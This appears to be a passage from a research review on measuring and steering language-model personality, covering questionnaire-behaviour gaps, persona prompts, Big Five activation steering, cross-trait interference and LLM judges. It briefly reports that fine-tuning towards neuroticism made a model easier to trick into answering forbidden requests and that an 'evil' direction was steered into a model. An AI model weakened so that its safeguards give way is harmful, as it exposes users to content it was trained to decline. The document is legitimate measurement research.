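If two policies differ by two standard deviations in both stated intention and behaviour, those differences alone can produce a correlation of 0.5. To check for this, the team tested whether settings with a larger gap in stated intention between the two policies also had a larger gap in behaviour. They did for the card task (r = 0.46) but not for sycophancy (r = −0.02).

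The negative correlations for implicit bias may have the same cause. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training taught models to express unbiased intentions but left their stereotyped associations in place, much as people who try to suppress a bias can show more of it. But the models' sorting barely changed with the policy. If a model endorses unbiased sorting more than intuitive sorting, and makes the same stereotyped pairings under both, the correlation will be negative without any effort to suppress bias.

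The personas made self-reports more consistent. A model's openness scores in the two designs correlated at 0.01 across matched settings without personas and at 0.61 with them. For intention, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67. Some of this increase is to be expected, because different characters provide a lasting basis for differences in openness and different random seeds do not. However, the personas did not bring behaviour into agreement with self-reports. None of the nine models that lacked a clearly positive correlation between the two in separate conversations gained one, and the average correlation for honesty fell.

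The personas were characters such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They didn't target deference or caution, so this experiment is weaker evidence about trait steering than the one by Han and colleagues.

### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

The sycophancy correlation dropped from 0.47 to −0.07 because filling in the questionnaire changed how the models behaved in the task that followed. The table shows average behaviour after each kind of questionnaire.

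| Questionnaire in the conversation | Dilemmas on which the model gave in | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Names independent judgement, or a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Names deferring to the user, or a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| None | 55% | 8.9 |

A model that has just agreed that it intends to use independent judgement is likely to act that way while its answers are still in the context. Without the questionnaire, the models gave in more than half the time, so a researcher who sees the stated intention match the behaviour may wrongly conclude that the questionnaire detected an existing tendency.

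The Big Five Inventory also changed behaviour, although it doesn't mention dilemmas or card games. The rate of giving in fell from 55% to 17%, and the number of cards rose from 8.9 to 13.2. Keeping the questionnaire general is not enough to stop it from affecting behaviour.

In a steering study, the same effect could make a persona prompt look more powerful than it is. Let *p* be 1 with the persona and 0 without it, *q* the questionnaire score and *b* the behaviour:

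$$q = gp + u, \qquad b = ap + cq + e.$$

The persona changes the questionnaire score by *g* and has a direct effect *a* on behaviour. The coefficient *c* is the effect on behaviour of having the questionnaire answers in the context, and *u* and *e* are noise. If *a* is zero and *c* is positive, behaviour still changes by *cg* and correlates with the questionnaire score. The team would find both a behavioural effect and apparent evidence of validity, but both would disappear in ordinary use, when the questionnaire answers are not in the context.

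Running the task in a fresh conversation, with the same persona prompt, sets *c* to zero. Putting the task before the questionnaire in one conversation would not solve the problem, because the model could then base its questionnaire answers on what it had just done in the task. A team can measure the effect by running the task both with and without the questionnaire in the context.

Yang and colleagues used a related effect to narrow the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Before each decision, they had the model state its assigned traits, identify which ones mattered in the situation, and plan an action that fitted them. The gap, measured as an average squared difference, shrank in 12 of 13 models and by 21% overall. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Some of the gap may therefore arise because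 models can act in character but don't always apply the character to the task. A developer could add such a reminder to a product, but results from a test with the reminder are weak evidence about a product without it.

### Prejudice, values and ordinary requests

The mismatch also appears outside personality tests. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality. Scores on related tests correlated as theory predicts, which would normally count as evidence of convergent validity. But the scores did not match behaviour in practical tasks such as writing reference letters, and some of the sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with it. A developer who chose the model with the lowest sexism score could get one that writes more sexist letters than a model with a higher score.

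Weak steering doesn't fully explain the mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), prompts describing risk-related dispositions had much stronger effects than activation steering with the same content, but still changed behaviour only slightly.

Card games and moral dilemmas are also unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real requests from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five candidate replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had completed questionnaires on their values and personality, which linked particular replies to values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each of eight open-weight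 models would produce each reply, then ranked each model's values and traits by the probabilities of the replies linked to them.

Rankings from two values questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74, and those from two Big Five questionnaires had one of 0.77. The questionnaires agreed much less with the rankings from replies, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for the Big Five. The Big Five figures are noisy because each ranking has only five places. For people, questionnaire profiles helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure things that are at least partly related.

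Song and colleagues then prompted seven of the models to answer as a member of a demographic group, such as women, people over 80 or right-wing voters. They compared the resulting changes in values with real differences in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of change and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.60 and 0.47 for the two questionnaires and −0.03 for the replies. The differences in the questionnaire answers were also more than three times as large as those between people.

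For the replies, the similarity averaged −0.03, but it was 0.65 for left-wing personas and −0.69 for right-wing ones, and 0.62 for women and −0.59 for men. The real differences for the two groups in each pair run in roughly opposite directions. Both prompts in a pair therefore probably changed the replies in much the same way, so that one matched the human pattern and the other reversed it. The personas affected the replies, but the effect may have had little to do with which group the prompt named.

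This method measures the probability of fixed replies rather than what the model would write, and an 80-year-old character might sensibly give a stranger the same advice as a 30-year-old. The study is therefore better evidence that questionnaires overstate a persona's effect than that the persona has no effect.

Song and colleagues also tested a possible reason for the difference. Models could usually tell which trait or value a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but almost never could for the requests and replies. The researchers therefore rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers to the original items but 24% with the rewritten ones, and the share fell in all eight models. The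 effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain. Some of the consistency in ordinary questionnaire answers therefore seems to come from recognisable wording. A steering team could give its model both versions, since a persona effect that appears only with the original wording is unlikely to carry over to ordinary requests.

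## Big Five activation steering scored by several tests

When a persona prompt calls a model talkative, the model can match that word to a questionnaire item. Activation steering adds no words to the prompt, but researchers calculate the steering direction from written examples. If those examples resemble the questionnaire, the same kind of overlap exists, but it is harder to see because the examples aren't in the prompt.

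### Trait directions from fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, calculated Big Five directions for Llama 3.3 70B. They first had the model answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. The model rated each item and explained its rating in character. Frising and Balcells calculated each character's five trait scores from the ratings and used the explanations as the character's description.

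They then gave the model each description together with ten ordinary requests, such as naming the primary colours, and recorded the activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

$$s_i = w^\top a_i + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here *s_i* is a trait score, *a_i* is the average activation for the characters with that score, *b* is a constant and ε_i is the error. The vector *w*, which has one weight for each number in the activation, is the steering direction.

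A good fit to these scores would mean little. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so each trait has at most 41 averages per request. The regression has 8,192 weights in *w*, enough to reproduce almost any set of 41 scores exactly.

Frising and Balcells ran a better test on new material, prompting the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated high from low adjectives cleanly, especially in the middle and late layers, so they carry information about the traits beyond the wording of the 50 items. Measuring how accurately the directions predict scores would also require leaving some characters out of the regression and predicting their scores.

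The five directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, but this is weak evidence that each trait can move without the others, because two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too. The cosine between two random directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, is typically about 0.01 in absolute value.

### Choosing five statements out of ten

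To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted best. They added the extraversion direction at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with strengths from −0.4 to 0.4. Beyond that range the model produced gibberish. As the strength rose, the model switched in steps from introverted statements to extraverted ones.

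The model always had to choose exactly five statements, so a tendency to agree can't explain this result. Social desirability could explain it, because "I make friends easily" is more flattering than "I would describe my experiences as somewhat dull". A direction that makes answers more flattering when added and less flattering when subtracted would produce the same pattern. The team also reports shifts on rating-scale items, but its detailed results are for this forced-choice test of extraversion.

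According to the paper, five of the ten statements also appear in the questionnaire behind the steering directions, but its list of the 50 questionnaire items contains six, two extraverted and four introverted. This overlap matters because the character descriptions consist of explanations for answers to those items. For example, the description of an outgoing character explains why that character is the life of the party. The direction that steered most reliably came from averaging activations over the whole prompt, including that explanation. It may therefore partly represent agreement with particular statements rather than extraversion in general. Reporting results for the shared and new statements separately would help, but writing the descriptions without the questionnaire would be better.

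When the team added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no observable effect. Upward steering had little room to raise extraversion further, but downward steering failed too. Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions outweigh changes to activations. Their procedure may have contributed, because they changed the activations at only one token, while the model could still use the whole description in its context.

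A forced choice can also hide an effect of steering. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of an extraverted choice by 4. Without a description, if the log-odds start at 0, the probability falls from 50% to 2%. If a description has already raised the log-odds to 7, the same steering lowers the probability from 99.9% to 95%, so the model's choice almost always stays the same. Recording the probabilities would show whether the description cancelled the effect of steering or outweighed it.

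Blas and colleagues combined a persona prompt with activation steering towards the same trait. In 13 of 14 models, the combination worked better than either method alone. They added the steering direction at every token of the answer and raised its strength until the text stopped being fluent.

The two studies also differ on open-ended writing. Frising and Balcells read their steered model's answers and saw little change, whereas Blas and colleagues found that activation steering beat persona prompting in 11 of 14 models. However, Blas and colleagues scored answers with a classifier trained on the same 1,000 statements they had used to calculate the steering directions. Steering makes text more like those statements, and the classifier gives such text higher scores, so the comparison may favour activation steering.

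### A questionnaire, situational tests and essays

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* allows a better check of convergent validity because it scores steered models with three tests. The Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) is a questionnaire of statements about "you", each with five options from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". TRAIT describes situations, such as losing one's keys before an important meeting, and a GPT model rates the steered model's reply from 1 to 5. In the writing style test, the steered model writes essays, and a classifier trained on human essays estimates the author's traits.

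On extraversion, fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but less well on the situational tests and essays. Activation steering in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two measures. Prompts with examples separated high from low extraversion most clearly overall, although nearly all high-extraversion replies to the situational tests scored 5 out of 5. These scores come from graphs, so the order of the methods is clearer than the exact gaps between them.

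Fine-tuning may have done best on the questionnaire because its training data resembled one. The team's personality examples asked whether the model agreed with statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things", followed by a yes or no. The team's emotion experiments fit this explanation. The best fine-tuning data there were sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and the fine-tuned Llama model expressed the intended emotion in 73.5% of open-ended answers but selected it in only 46.7% of multiple-choice self-reports. In both experiments, fine-tuning worked best on the test most like its training examples. The explanation is tentative because the paper is inconsistent about how well fine-tuning did on the questionnaire, and its appendix ranks prompting first on that test.

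Weak results on the essays may also be partly the classifier's fault. It was right about only 60.8% of human essays, on labels with two options. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, it shrinks any difference in the proportion of extraverted essays by a factor of

$$2 \times 0.608 - 1 = 0.216.$$

Steering that turned every essay from introverted to extraverted would then raise the proportion classified as extraverted only from 39% to 61%. Heavily steered essays may be easier to classify than human ones, so the actual rise could be larger. The situational tests have a different limitation, which is that a judge can hardly find a trait difference between similar replies. For example, when a team-mate in a group project was not doing his share, the versions of Llama steered towards high and low agreeableness both recommended raising the issue with him, as did the unsteered model.

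### Five traits that move together

Developers would like a separate control for each trait. *Persona cartography charting language model personality*, a project that fine-tunes models towards Big Five traits, aims for "many independent dials". Many studies check only whether the intended trait changed. For example, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) adjusts features inside the model for one trait at a time. The paper says other traits will probably change too, but leaves measuring this to future work.

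In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured all five traits. They applied the steering method from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) to Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Ministral 8B. Before any adjustment, steering Llama towards openness instead of away from it raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5.

The trait directions overlapped, so the team tried removing the overlap. The basic operation subtracts from one direction the part that lies along another:

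$$d_i \leftarrow d_i - \beta\,(d_i \cdot d_j)\,d_j.$$

Both directions have length 1. The subtraction removes the whole overlap when β = 1 and half of it when β = 0.5. The team tried the full and half versions only on pairs whose absolute cosine was above 0.5. A greedy version took the traits in order and made each direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Two symmetric versions adjusted all five directions together. The team intended one of these to be softer, but both made the directions almost exactly perpendicular.

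The table shows Llama's results after the stricter symmetric adjustment. Each row is a steered trait, and each number is the score with upward steering minus the score with downward steering. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers to interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory.

| Steered trait | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
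| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.88 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 2.89 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −1.38 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

The intended changes average 3.14 points and the off-target changes 2.18, ignoring the sign. Steering towards openness raised extraversion slightly more than it raised openness. In 18 of the 20 off-target cells, flattering traits rose or fell together and neuroticism moved the opposite way. Ministral shows this pattern in all 20 cells. Its neuroticism direction hardly changed neuroticism but lowered the other four traits by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

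Perpendicular directions can still interfere because the angle between two steering directions does not determine what each one does to the model's answers. For small changes, the effect of direction *i* on the score for trait *j* is roughly

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot v_i,$$

where *v_i* is the steering direction and *g_j* is the direction in which the score for trait *j* rises fastest. In two dimensions, let the extraversion direction be (1, 0) and the agreeableness direction (0, 1). If the judged agreeableness score rises fastest along (0.6, 0.8), each unit of extraversion steering also raises agreeableness by 0.6. To prevent this, the extraversion direction would have to be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and making it perpendicular to the agreeableness steering direction does not achieve that.

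The greedy adjustment worked better than the paper's summary suggests. In Llama, it reversed the effects of steering towards conscientiousness and extraversion, which fell by about 3 points instead of rising. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the order of adjustment had destroyed the meaning of the directions. But their diagnostics include a direction exactly opposite to the original, and software for this calculation can flip signs arbitrarily. If the sign is ignored, the greedy version's off-target changes average 1.61 points, compared with 2.18 for the symmetric version, and its intended changes average 2.99. In Ministral, the improvement was only from 1.75 to 1.60.

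Some of the interference may also come from the scoring. The numbers in the extraversion row are multiples of one eighth and those in the openness row are multiples of one tenth, matching the Big Five Inventory's eight extraversion items and ten openness items. This suggests that the judge rated all five traits from answers to questions about the steered trait. A judge rating neuroticism from an answer about talkativeness has little evidence except tone. Asking separate questions about each trait would probably reduce the off-target changes, but it is unclear by how much.

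Removing the overlap also seemed to make the text less fluent. For openness in Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 with upward steering and from 3.8 to 2.8 with downward steering. The unadjusted figures come from the earlier paper, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the drop.

### Hitting a target profile with dials that interfere

In contrast, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report minimal interference between traits. They calculated the directions one at a time, using activations already shifted by varying amounts along the earlier directions. Each new direction therefore had to work whether or not the earlier ones were active.

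They steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, with neutral targets for the other two traits. The steered model came close to this profile. A general shift towards flattering answers could not have produced it, because high extraversion is flattering while low agreeableness and high neuroticism are not. Matching this profile is therefore a harder test than raising several desirable traits at once.

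Still, a model can reach a target profile even when the dials interfere with each other. Suppose one unit on the extraversion dial raises extraversion by 1 and agreeableness by 0.6, while one unit on the agreeableness dial raises agreeableness by 1 and extraversion by 0.6. Setting the extraversion dial to 1.56 and the agreeableness dial to −0.94 raises extraversion by 1 and leaves agreeableness unchanged. Hoppe and colleagues chose the strengths that scored best with the same GPT-4 judge they used for evaluation, so their settings could have compensated for interference in this way. A table like Bhandari and colleagues', with one dial moved at a time, would show whether the dials interfere.

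The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one profile, in which only two traits were meant to stay unchanged. The model's replies to questionnaire statements were limited to 20 tokens, so the test was closer to a questionnaire than to ordinary writing. The team excluded simple chaining of separately trained directions from the comparison because it made the text incoherent before it changed the traits much.

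Persona prompts may change off-target traits less than activation steering does. Off-target changes averaged 18% of the intended change with the extraversion prompt in *Memory Inception*, and 69% with the adjusted directions of Bhandari and colleagues. But the first experiment used questionnaire answers, and the second used a judge that probably saw answers about only one trait, so the gap may come as much from the measures as from the steering.

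Off-target effects can also go beyond the Big Five. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, activation steering towards agreeableness made Llama agree more with stereotypes, and fine-tuning towards neuroticism made it easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. Scores on all five traits would not have revealed either change.

### How much cross-trait change to expect

A model that changed only one trait would be unlike people, whose Big Five traits correlate. If two traits correlate at *r*, people who are one standard deviation higher on one are on average *r* standard deviations higher on the other. When steering changes trait *i* by Δ_i standard deviations, a humanlike change in trait *j* would therefore be

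$$\Delta_j = r_{ij}\,\Delta_i.$$

If extraversion and another trait have a correlation of 0.3, a rise of 2 standard deviations in extraversion should come with a rise of 0.6 standard deviations in the other trait. In the Llama table, the off-target changes average 69% of the intended ones. If the scales have similar spreads, human correlations would have to average about 0.7 to match this, far higher than psychologists usually find between Big Five scales. The benchmark is rough because it describes how traits go together across people, not what happens when one person becomes more extraverted.

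The Big Two model groups the Big Five into stability (conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). If steered models follow this grouping, steering towards extraversion should move openness more than conscientiousness. Blas and colleagues found that the correlations between traits in their steered models did not match this pattern.

Bhandari and colleagues' tables allow the same check. An off-target change counts as positive if it goes in the same direction (flattering or unflattering) as the steered trait, and as negative otherwise. In Llama, the average change is 2.62 points within a Big Two group and 1.64 between groups, so the human grouping is visible, but on top of a large shift in all the traits. In Ministral, the averages are 1.61 within groups and 1.83 between them, so the grouping is absent.

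A researcher can estimate how much of an effect is specific to its trait by subtracting the average signed change in the other four traits from the intended change. In Llama, this leaves 1.69 points for extraversion, 1.67 for conscientiousness, 1.09 for neuroticism, 0.87 for agreeableness and only 0.25 for openness. The subtraction also removes some legitimate overlap between traits, so these numbers are probably too low, but the openness direction clearly had little effect specific to openness.

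A steering team could measure the general shift directly by calculating a direction for cheerful versus gloomy writing from examples that don't mention personality. If that direction produces the same five trait changes as the extraversion direction, there is no reason to call either one extraversion. Questions with two equally flattering options would separate out social desirability. Correlations between human trait scores can't separate it out alone, because they come partly from people's own wish to look good.

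### Filling in a table for a steered model

The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains correlations across respondents, so a team claiming that steering moved an average score also needs a table of score changes. The team should give every test to the same background personas with and without steering, in fresh conversations, and score each trait from questions written for that trait. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* (Handa, Wu and colleagues) uses a dataset with equal numbers of high-trait and low-trait responses, which makes the comparison between steering methods fairer.

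The methods use different scales, so the team should divide each change in score by the standard deviation of the unsteered scores across personas, which steering can't shrink. The following invented results are for a model steered towards extraversion.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Situational test | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Openness | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Agreeableness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
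| Conscientiousness | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neuroticism | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Extraversion rises by every method, which is evidence of convergent validity, and it changes more than any other trait in every column, which is evidence of discriminant validity. The other four traits all move in the flattering direction on the questionnaire, by 0.75 on average, but they move by only about 0.23 on the situational test. Much of the off-target change on the questionnaire therefore seems to come from how the model answers questionnaires, and this probably also inflates the 1.6 for extraversion. Openness rises in all three columns, so its rise is more likely to be a real side effect, and one that the Big Two model would predict.

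Averages can agree even if the methods measure different things, so the team should also calculate each persona's change and correlate the changes across methods. If the shy student's extraversion rises more than the retired sailor's on the questionnaire, it should also rise more in the essays. Every persona receives the same steering, so the steering itself can't produce this correlation.

### Random directions of equal size

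Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs it. The model may drift towards a default answer, lose track of reverse-keyed items or write more bluntly, and each of these could change a trait score. A random direction of the same length shows how much change comes from the disturbance alone. To make one, the team draws a vector *z* of independent normal random numbers and rescales it to the length of the real direction *v*:

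$$v_{\text{random}} = \lVert v \rVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

It then adds this vector at the same layers and tokens, with the same strength, and fills in the whole table again.

One random direction is not enough, because it might affect extraversion by chance. With *R* random directions, of which *m* change the score at least as much as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{R+1}.$$

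With 19 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. If 99 random directions changed extraversion on the invented situational test by at most 0.4, the real direction's change of 0.9 would stand out, but an off-target change of 0.3 would not, no matter how consistently it appeared across personas.

Bhandari and colleagues subtracted the downward result from the upward one, which removes any damage common to both. It does not remove effects that reverse with the sign, and a random direction can have those too. Ministral's neuroticism direction changed every trait except neuroticism, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. These changes might reflect a poorly estimated trait, or any direction of that size might produce them in this model. The study did not include random directions, which could have distinguished these explanations.

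A random direction may be too weak a control. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector lies mostly along directions where they vary little. The directions of greatest variance in Frising and Balcells' data are a stricter control, and they did not steer the forced choice systematically. This suggests that the extraversion vector worked because of its direction, not just its magnitude.

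Shuffling the trait scores gives an even closer control. The team would randomly reassign the 406 characters' extraversion scores, repeat the averaging and regression, and rescale the result to the original length. The new direction would come from the same descriptions and procedure but would contain no information about who is extraverted. Outgoing characters may also have more cheerful descriptions, and the shuffle does not control for that difference in tone, so the team would still need the cheerful-versus-gloomy direction.

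## Trait scores from language-model judges and human raters

Much of the evidence for activation steering comes from model judges. A judge scores ordinary replies, which avoids many problems of self-report, but its scores can also lack measurement invariance. If steering changes the wording that a judge responds to more than it changes what the model does, scores from before and after steering are not comparable, just as questionnaire scores are not comparable when item intercepts have shifted.

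### One trait description, several uses

The usual procedure comes from Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A researcher writes a short description of a trait, and a strong language model turns it into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The target model answers twenty of the questions under all ten prompts. The steering direction is the average activation over replies to the eliciting prompts minus the average over replies to the suppressing prompts. The researcher then steers the model along this direction while it answers the other twenty questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100.

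*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team validated this judge against human ratings. Agreement between people and the judge on the same text doesn't show that the text, the questions and the rubric are independent of the steering. In this procedure they aren't, because they all come from one description.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the procedure to make ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They describe an outgoing character as talkative, assertive and fond of group activities. If the prompts call for enthusiasm about groups, the questions give the model a chance to express it and the rubric gives points for it, a high score shows that steering reproduced this description. New questions can show whether a direction works beyond the old ones, but not whether the description captures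 extraversion. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the steering examples and the test are too alike for their agreement to be much evidence of validity.

The judge sometimes also helps choose the steering examples. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies they used to calculate their steering directions, and kept a pair only if the reply with the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The same judge later scored the steered model. If it scores replies too highly for using a word such as "kind", that bias can influence the steering direction and then raise the final score.

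Feng and colleagues also ran a more independent test on PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per trait written by another team. GPT-4o judged the answers using a different rubric. The steered Llama 3 8B averaged 9.60 out of 10 when the scores for the two ends of each trait were added together, so the directions work beyond the questions generated with them. The benchmark is less useful for ranking methods, because a prompt with a model-written trait description scored 9.43 and fine-tuning scored 9.61, also close to the maximum.

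### Three judges and three experts

To check that their results did not depend on using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Feng and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same steered replies. At each steering direction and strength, the three judges' average scores were within 3.4 points of one another on the 100-point scale. Averages can match even when judges disagree about individual replies, so this mainly shows that no judge was much stricter than the others.

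To check the language-model judges, three human experts rated 200 replies from 1 to 5 without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's scores. The replies covered ten steering directions, four strengths and five questions. For each direction, the team correlated the experts' average rating with each judge's score. The correlations averaged 0.91 for both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude.

This is good evidence that the judges can tell strongly steered replies from weakly steered ones. It says less about replies steered equally strongly. Suppose a share *B* of the variance in both sets of scores comes from differences between the four strengths, and that people and the judge agree perfectly about those differences. If their scores correlate at *r_w* among replies of the same strength, the overall correlation is

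$$r = B + (1-B)\,r_w.$$

With *B* = 0.8 and *r_w* = 0.5, the result is 0.90. Reporting the correlation within each strength would show how much of the 0.91 comes from this source.

The experts used the same rubric as the judges. Their agreement with the judges shows that the judges applied it much as people did, but if the rubric defined agreeableness poorly, the experts' ratings would have the same faults.

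### Why some traits barely move

Scores from the first of these judges, GPT-4.1-mini, show that steering works unevenly. The table covers five of the ten directions in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A strength of 0 means no steering.

| Direction | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
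| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Zeng and colleagues measured this variation across 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if its score was at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points at the highest steering strength. They called it steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if its score started below 70 and hardly rose, or if the model did not produce the examples needed to calculate a direction.

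| Domain | Traits | Qwen: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

In the general style and personality domain, "evil" was one of five intractable traits for gpt-oss, because the model refused to write evil examples. The most steerable traits were mostly exaggerated styles, such as hyperbole in both models and impoliteness in Qwen. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that specific style cues responded well to steering and whole identities did not. Success with humour or hyperbole is therefore weak evidence that a method can control conscientiousness.

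The categories depend partly on how Zeng and colleagues measured them. A trait that starts at 93 cannot gain 10 points, and they steered only upwards. Under their rule, the dependable direction in the first table would count as "natural", even though steering against it lowered the score by 24.6 points. They also averaged the gain over several layers. When Feng and colleagues tried the solitary direction at five layers with a strength of 1, the score rose by about 15 points at the best layer but only 6 on average, so the trait would be "steerable" by its best-layer gain and "intractable" by its average gain.

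The choice of test also matters. Self-interest and antagonism both describe low agreeableness, but Qwen's self-interest score reached only 20.8 out of 100 on the generated questions, while Llama scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism on PersonalityBench. The model, questions and rubric all differed, so a claim that safety training makes a trait hard to steer needs evidence from more than one model and test.

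An average can hide how steering affected individual replies. Zeng and colleagues calculated an "evil" direction from a less restricted version of gpt-oss and added it to the original model. The average score rose to 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 48.6, which would require every score to be 0 or 100. Most replies must therefore have scored near one end of the scale, as either very evil or hardly evil at all.

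The judge in this audit was gpt-oss, one of the two models under test. The team compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model, and the two judges gave similar curves. This comparison covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, so the judge's scores for the five broad personality traits remain untested. The audit also did not compare its steering directions with random directions of equal size, so some of the smaller gains may not be specific to the trait.

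All nine agent traits, including resourceful, collaborative and ethical, counted as natural in both models. This may accurately describe assistants trained to complete tasks. A halo effect could produce the same result, if the judge scores a competent reply highly on every trait because the reply is good overall. Having the judge score competent replies written to show a lack of curiosity or collaboration would distinguish these explanations.

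### Forgiving words and smaller payments

Sun and Zhang tested steering in games where a model's decision is a number. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B gave $15 on average. When steered along an altruism direction at a strength of 3, it gave up to $55, so steering changed its decision as well as the language around it.

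The language changed even more. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per reply without steering and 1.1 times at a steering strength of 3. In another game, the model had caused the other player to lose $100 and chose how much to pay in compensation. As the strength rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only half.

In a trust game, a model steered with a forgiveness direction chose how much money to send to a player who had betrayed it. As steering became stronger, the judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with a cautious sum of around $30. Someone who read only the ratings would conclude that the steered model was more willing to trust the other player again.

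The trait descriptions may have contributed, because a judge that follows them should reward emphasis whether or not the decision matches it. The description of altruism begins "Responses that emphasize benefiting other people", and the one for forgiveness also asks for responses that "emphasize" second chances. Rating the decision with a separate rubric, with the explanation removed, would show how much of the rating depends on the explanation. The amount sent is not a perfect measure of forgiveness either, since cautious repayment can be a reasonable way to forgive someone.

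### Twenty-five models described in three ways

Sun and Zhang compared a judge's scores with decisions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a spring 2026 study by Juan Manuel Contreras, compared scores from self-reports, language-model judges and human raters. It steered no models, but it is useful here because it scored the same models in all three ways.

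Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. One reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Of the 300 items, 240 used an agreement scale and 60 offered a choice of actions in a scenario. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

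A factor analysis of the agreement items found five factors and kept 100 items. The factors were responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue). The loadings were nearly the same in the first and second halves of the runs, with a similarity of at least 0.957 for each factor, where 1 means an identical pattern. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93.

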